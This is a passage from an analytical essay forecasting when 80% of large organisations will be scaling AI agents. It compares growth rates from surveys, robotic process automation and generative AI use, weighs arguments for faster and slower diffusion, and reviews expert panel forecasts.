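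The table applies each growth rate to agents, starting from 40% in May 2026.

| Reference class | Change in share | Slope a year | Agents reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at large organisations (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 27% to 40% in ten months | 0.69 | January 2029 |
| RPA at scale, 2017 to 2020 (Deloitte) | 3% to 13% | 0.55 | Late summer 2029 |
| The same, leaving out the year the unit changed | – | 0.44 | Mid-2030 |
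| Adults using generative AI (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis) | 44.6% to 54.6% in a year | 0.40 | Late 2030 |
| Workers using generative AI in the past week (The FRED Blog) | 28.2% to 39.2% in 21 months | 0.28 | Autumn 2032 |
| Organisations using any AI, 2018 to 2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 47% to 89% | 0.28 | Late 2032 |

The choice of reference class moves the date by almost four years.

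### Why the January 2029 date is fragile

Two surveys can't show whether the line is the right shape, because a line fits any two points exactly. Sampling error alone could also change the forecast a lot. The 2026 figure comes from 595 respondents at large organisations, and a random sample of that size is often wrong by two percentage points. Agents would reach 80% in spring 2030 if the true shares were 29% and 38%, and in spring 2028 if they were 25% and 42%. McKinsey's respondents are also not a random sample, and each of them decides what "scaling" means.

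Organisations with no agents are a bigger obstacle to reaching 80%. In 2026, 17% of large organisations were piloting agents, 16% were experimenting and 27% had none. If every organisation now piloting or experimenting began scaling, the share scaling agents would be 73%. At least seven more points must come from organisations that have not begun, and that group shrank by only three points between the surveys. At the same pace in log-odds, it would fall to 20% in autumn 2028 and to 10% in 2033. The share scaling agents would reach 80% between those dates or later, because some companies will still be running trials.

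This calculation is as fragile as the other, because a three-point fall is also within sampling error. But it shows that the odds doubled because of companies that had already started, and the supply of such companies will shrink.

Smaller organisations stayed at about 22%, so a forecast for all companies based on the same survey could not use the 0.69 slope. The question about large firms avoids this problem, but quoting its answer as "when agents will be everywhere" would reintroduce it.

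### From breadth to depth

Even if 80% of large firms are scaling agents in 2029, agents may be doing very little of large firms' work. Suppose those scaling agents do so in three of McKinsey's 11 functions, the current average for firms scaling agents, and that agents do a tenth of the work in those functions. If the functions are equal in size, agents do 0.8 × 3/11 × 0.1, or about 2%, of all large firms' work.

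Generative AI in general already has this pattern. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used generative AI for. Adoption was above 20% in four out of five occupations, but no task exceeded 70%, and for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who did them used generative AI. People with the same job often differed in their use of it.

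Use in clerical and administrative work was lower than experts had predicted from the nature of the tasks. The researchers suggest modest technical skills, compliance rules and data privacy as possible reasons. This matters here because RPA and chatbots were aimed at the same work.

Depth of use, measured here as the share of work hours that generative AI assists, has its own growth rate. According to the FRED Blog, generative AI assisted 4.1% of American work hours in the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, a slope of about 0.26 a year in log-odds. At that rate the share would be around 16% in mid-2030 and 18% at the end of that year. Workers reported saving 2.2% of all hours in 2026, about a third of the assisted hours. If that ratio held, they would report saving about 6% of all hours at the end of 2030.

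### Discounting what companies say they will do

Many surveys also cover companies' plans. McKinsey's figures on job cuts, 32% expected and 14% reported, show how much to discount plans of that kind. The same ratio would reduce this year's expected 39% to 17%.

The forecast would be 21% if respondents overestimate by the same 18 points each year, and 14% if companies repeat last year's result. A forecast of 17%, with a range of perhaps 10% to 25%, is reasonable. The ratio comes from a single year, but Tinkoff and colleagues found the same shortfall in every business function they asked about.

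RPA plans did no better. By May 2019, only a quarter to a half of the RPA starts that companies in Deloitte's 2017 survey planned for the next two years had happened, depending on which of Deloitte's two figures for 2017 is right.

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Applying the McKinsey ratio would reduce the executives' figure to 0.3%, although the ratio is a poor fit here because it counts the companies making cuts, not the size of the cuts.

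The discount does not apply to firms' plans to use AI at all, which the Census data showed to be fairly accurate.

### Arguments for faster diffusion

Agents differ from RPA in ways that could justify forecasting faster growth for them. An agent can improve when its supplier releases a better model, whereas an RPA robot installed in 2017 did the same job in 2020 unless a developer had changed it. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so a company that tried an agent in 2025 and gave up might succeed with the same project now.

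The best evidence against expecting much from this is that smaller organisations had access to the same improving models and did not scale agents any faster. Weekly use of generative AI at work also grew at a moderate pace through two years of rapid progress. However, the evidence doesn't rule out that models became good enough for much office work only recently, after McKinsey's last survey.

Agents can also do part of their own installation, because coding agents can now write many of the connections between systems that staff and consultants used to write. If connecting systems takes eight months of a 24-month rollout and agents cut that to one, the rollout takes 17 months. If adoption speeds up in proportion, a growth rate of 0.50 becomes 0.71.

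Agents would not shorten the other 16 months, which are spent on approvals and retraining. Lieven Van der Veken of McKinsey nevertheless says executives used to look for the right outside partner but now ask what they need to build AI tools themselves.

Use may also spread from one task to the next. Bick and colleagues found in 2026 that workers who did tasks where generative AI was common were more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that people need to learn to use it only once, in which case they will use it more as they gain experience. The same might hold for a company that has learned to give one agent safe access to its systems, but this is untested, and companies, unlike people, have to approve each new use.

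These advantages justify raising the growth rate taken from RPA. Large organisations were already benefiting from better models and cheaper integration in the time between the two surveys, so raising the 0.69 as well would count these advantages twice.

### Arguments for slower diffusion

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the models' capabilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks whose results are easy to check and how well it performs on long, open-ended ones.

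*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet and argued that use lags decades behind invention in safety-critical fields. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean predictable, which is a reason for caution about forecasts that fit a curve to two surveys.

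One reply is that sufficiently capable AI would remove the obstacles. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar objection to the essay, stressing how different superintelligent AI would be from earlier inventions. If AI does remove the obstacles before 2029, no reference class from the 2010s will be of much use. Kapoor and colleagues' own article offers a more modest reply, treating obstacles as things to study and remove, for example by making drug testing faster. Companies and governments can therefore change how much organisational limits slow diffusion, and the argument does not supply a growth rate.

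This argument also has less force for the 80% question, because a large company needs to scale agents in only one function and can choose the easiest, such as IT or software engineering. Companies that find claims handling or procurement too difficult will still count if they scale agents in another function. Slow organisations should therefore limit how deeply each company uses agents much more than how many companies scale them.

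Cost is a more immediate limit. Michael Chui of McKinsey observes that the price per token has fallen but companies' token use has risen faster. His colleague Tara Balakrishnan thinks an organisation's ability to absorb change is increasingly the limiting factor. McKinsey sells help with that, which is a reason to discount its opinion somewhat, but its survey also supports her view.

### What expert panels expect

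The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so they gave considered answers. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that quotes the results, experts expected generative AI to assist 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030.

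The 2030 figure is almost exactly what the FRED Blog's trend gives if it continues. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the experts may have extended the same trend. The market's traders were much less certain, giving a 31% chance to a share below 15% and a 20% chance to one above 50%, though very little money was at stake.

The panel's best-known forecast is about capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming this would happen, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical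 occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, but it doesn't require anyone to have bought the system.

A forecast of 2050 for agents that outperform top professionals in every occupation is compatible with a forecast of 2029 or 2030 for the 80% question, which concerns companies scaling agents. A company that widely deploys an agent for password resets and invoice queries in its IT department is scaling agents, even though that agent falls far short of outperforming top professionals in every occupation.

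The panel was too cautious about the near future of the models. When its survey opened, the longest software task that an AI had completed with 80% reliability was one that would take a human expert 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but on 8 May, while the survey was still open, a new Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is a reason to expect models to improve faster than the panel does, but it doesn't show that companies will move faster.

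In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but expected growth and employment to stay close to their historical trends. Some pointed out that earlier technologies took a long time to raise productivity. The economists answered before most of the AI progress of 2026.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts AI milestones from models' measured abilities, and its dates are slightly earlier than before. One milestone is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. That company would be better prepared to adopt AI than any other, so the milestone could arrive years before an insurer lets an agent settle claims.

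### The range, and what would change it

Agents' own growth rate is 0.69, and the rates for other classes are slower. The RPA rate is 0.44 if we leave out the year when Deloitte changed its unit, and averaging it with the three rates for generative AI and AI in general gives 0.35. No formula determines how to weight 0.69 against 0.35. Agents' own trend is the most relevant evidence but rests on two surveys, while the other trends are longer but come from technologies less similar to agents. Equal weights give 0.52 and put the 80% mark in late 2029, so the 2030 survey would be the first to report it.

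A fair range is wide. The following chances are a judgement based on the calculations above: about 10% that the 2028 survey or an earlier one reports 80%, 30% by the 2029 survey, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2033. The remaining 25% covers a later date or a plateau like RPA's. The shares to look for on the way are:

| Slope a year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 49% | 57% | 66% | 73% |
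| 0.52 | 53% | 65% | 76% | 84% |
| 0.69 | 57% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

The 2027 result alone will not settle much, because sampling error could easily turn 53% into 49% or 57%. A figure below 45% would be a better reason to change the forecast, and would move the most likely date into the 2030s. A rise in the share of organisations that had scaled agents and then abandoned them would also be a better reason, but McKinsey does not yet ask about this.

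The share of respondents with no agents matters as much as the headline figure. If it fell from 27% to below 20% in 2027, the worry about a plateau would be much weaker, and the 2029 survey would become a serious candidate. If adoption also began to rise at smaller organisations, that would suggest agents had become cheap and simple enough to install without a large company's IT department, which would justify forecasting a faster rate for large firms too. The most useful measure of depth is the share of respondents scaling agents in any single function, which had not passed 12% in 2026.
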